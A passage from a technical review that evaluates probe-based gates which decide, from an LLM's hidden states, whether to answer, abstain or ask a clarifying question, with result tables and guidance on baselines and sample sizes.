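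His gate lets the model answer only if the probe's answerability score and the output confidence are both above their thresholds. It needs both because confidence hardly separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones the model gets wrong, and the answerability score hardly separates the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right.

Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, fixed them, and then counted errors on another set. A low error count could be luck, so he used the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose the gate answers none of 41 unanswerable questions. If its true error rate were q, the chance of no errors would be (1 − q)⁴¹, which falls to 5% when q is 7%. The gate therefore meets the 15% limit with 95% confidence. One error in 28 questions gives an upper bound of 16%, just over the limit.

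For Llama-3.1-8B, all four gates Wagner compared met both limits:

| Gate | Coverage of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Output confidence only | 0.31 |
| Answerability only | 0.44 |
| Both thresholds | 0.75 |
| One score learned from both signals | 0.81 |

The test set had only 16 questions that Llama answered correctly, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.81 is one question. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold gate met both limits in 68 of them, and its average coverage was 0.59. In the original split, the gate met both limits for only two of the five models. The advantage of using both signals is plausible, but these samples are too small to measure it well.

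SelfAware is also easier for the probe because the wording of its questions helps reveal which ones are unanswerable. On CREPE, Wagner's gates met a 15% limit on false premises in four of the five models, but those four would answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions, which few users would accept.

These limits also apply only to questions like those used for calibration. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise sets thresholds on held-out data and claims no guarantee if the distribution of questions changes.

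### A gate that lost to a one-line prompt

Kamiński and colleagues tested a gate on kinds of question that its probe had not been trained on. To test it on math problems, for example, they trained the probe on passage questions and SelfAware. They applied Platt scaling using held-out questions from the training datasets, set the threshold at 0.5, and replaced the answers to flagged questions with a fixed abstention. The table shows how often each model either abstained on an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly.

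| Model | No intervention | One-line abstention prompt | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.8% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 37.8% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.7% | 66.3% | 60.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.5% | 58.2% | 51.5% |

The gate did much better than no intervention but worse than the prompt in every model. It fell short of the prompt mainly because of its threshold. In the two models where the researchers examined this, Qwen and Granite, the gate flagged 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD questions. The probe usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance, but a single threshold couldn't work for both datasets.

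With the gate, Qwen abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions but also on 64% of the answerable ones. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, those rates would give 86 correct abstentions and 579 unnecessary ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased Qwen's score to 60.3%, still below the prompt's 63.6%.

This seems to conflict with SOMA's comparison, where the probe method did better than the *AbstentionBench* prompt. But that probe was trained on SUM, and Qian and colleagues chose its threshold using problems from SUM and UMWP. A probe gate may therefore be useful when the developer has labelled examples of the questions the model will face, but much less useful for new kinds of questions.

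### Why good detection didn't improve conversations

Kamiński and colleagues also tested a gate on their multi-turn conversations, using a probe trained on other conversations from the same benchmark. When the gate fired, the model asked one clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with a fact that hadn't yet come up in the conversation.

The gate detected missing information fairly well. It caught 68% to 90% of the underspecified turns. Between 74% and 88% of the turns it flagged were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that flagged the same number of turns at random. But the percentage of final answers that were correct did not reliably improve.

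| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Recap of all the user's messages | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |

Compared with no intervention, the probe gate clearly helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen, and made no clear difference to Ministral. A recap of the user's messages before the final answer worked at least as well as the gate in every model, and much better in Qwen and Granite.

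Kamiński and colleagues included the gate with the true labels to find out whether better detection would help. This gate always asked when information was missing and never asked otherwise, yet its success rate was at most 8 points higher than the probe gate's. For Qwen, even perfect detection was worse than no intervention. Most of the remaining problem must therefore arise after detection.

One reason is that the model often asked unhelpful questions. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, it asked at least one question that none of the unrevealed facts could answer. In all four models, a gate that made the model keep asking until the user had revealed every fact did better than the gate with the true labels. More persistent questioning may help, but in a real system the number of facts left to reveal would be unknown.

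Another reason is that answering too early did little harm in this benchmark. In the muffin conversation, the gate failed to stop Qwen from answering at the third turn, and Qwen calculated 144 dollars before Maria had mentioned her donation. When she mentioned it in the next turn, Qwen corrected the answer to 108 dollars. This conversation counts as a success, but a real user might have taken the first answer and left. The probe gate reduced the rate of premature answers from 92–99% to 23–69%, so it may be more useful in practice than the final success rates suggest. The gate also required 0.5 to 1.1 more user messages per conversation.

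The researchers also tried to set the threshold from explicit costs. They set the cost of an extra exchange at 0.1 and added 0.7 if the user had already said enough. Their formula for the threshold is

τ = (0.1 + 0.7 − 1 + accuracy) / (accuracy + 0.7)

The formula gives 0.31 at an accuracy of 60%. It assumes that asking a question always leads to a correct answer, but in the results it often doesn't. The new threshold made little difference in three models and reduced Gemma's success rate from 58.4% to 40.7%. Kamiński and colleagues don't recommend deploying their gates as a safeguard.

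### What to compare a gate with

A developer should test a probe gate against cheaper methods on the same questions and with the same model.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A one-line instruction to abstain | Whether the gate is better than a method that needs no training |
| A classifier that sees only the prompt or the written reasoning | Whether the hidden states add anything |
| The same action on every question, or on a random selection | Whether the benefit comes from the probe or from the action |
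| A gate given the true labels | How much a better probe could help |

The developer has to run the prompt comparison on the model they will deploy. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on two older OpenAI models. With the instruction, GPT-4o abstained on all 100 questions, but the even older GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. Every question required abstention, so the test couldn't measure how often the instruction would cause unnecessary refusals.

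The test should also include any other changes the developer makes to the model's hidden states. Luo and colleagues found that editing the states to improve a model's answers degraded the score they used for abstention. They trained a small map to reconstruct the original states from the edited ones, which removed 63% of the interference in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reading the score from a separate, unedited run avoids the problem but doubles the computation.

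Finally, the test needs enough unanswerable questions from real use. To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses at most 5% of them, a developer needs at least 59, and the gate must catch every one. If 10% of users' questions are unanswerable, the developer would have to label about 590 randomly chosen questions to find that many.
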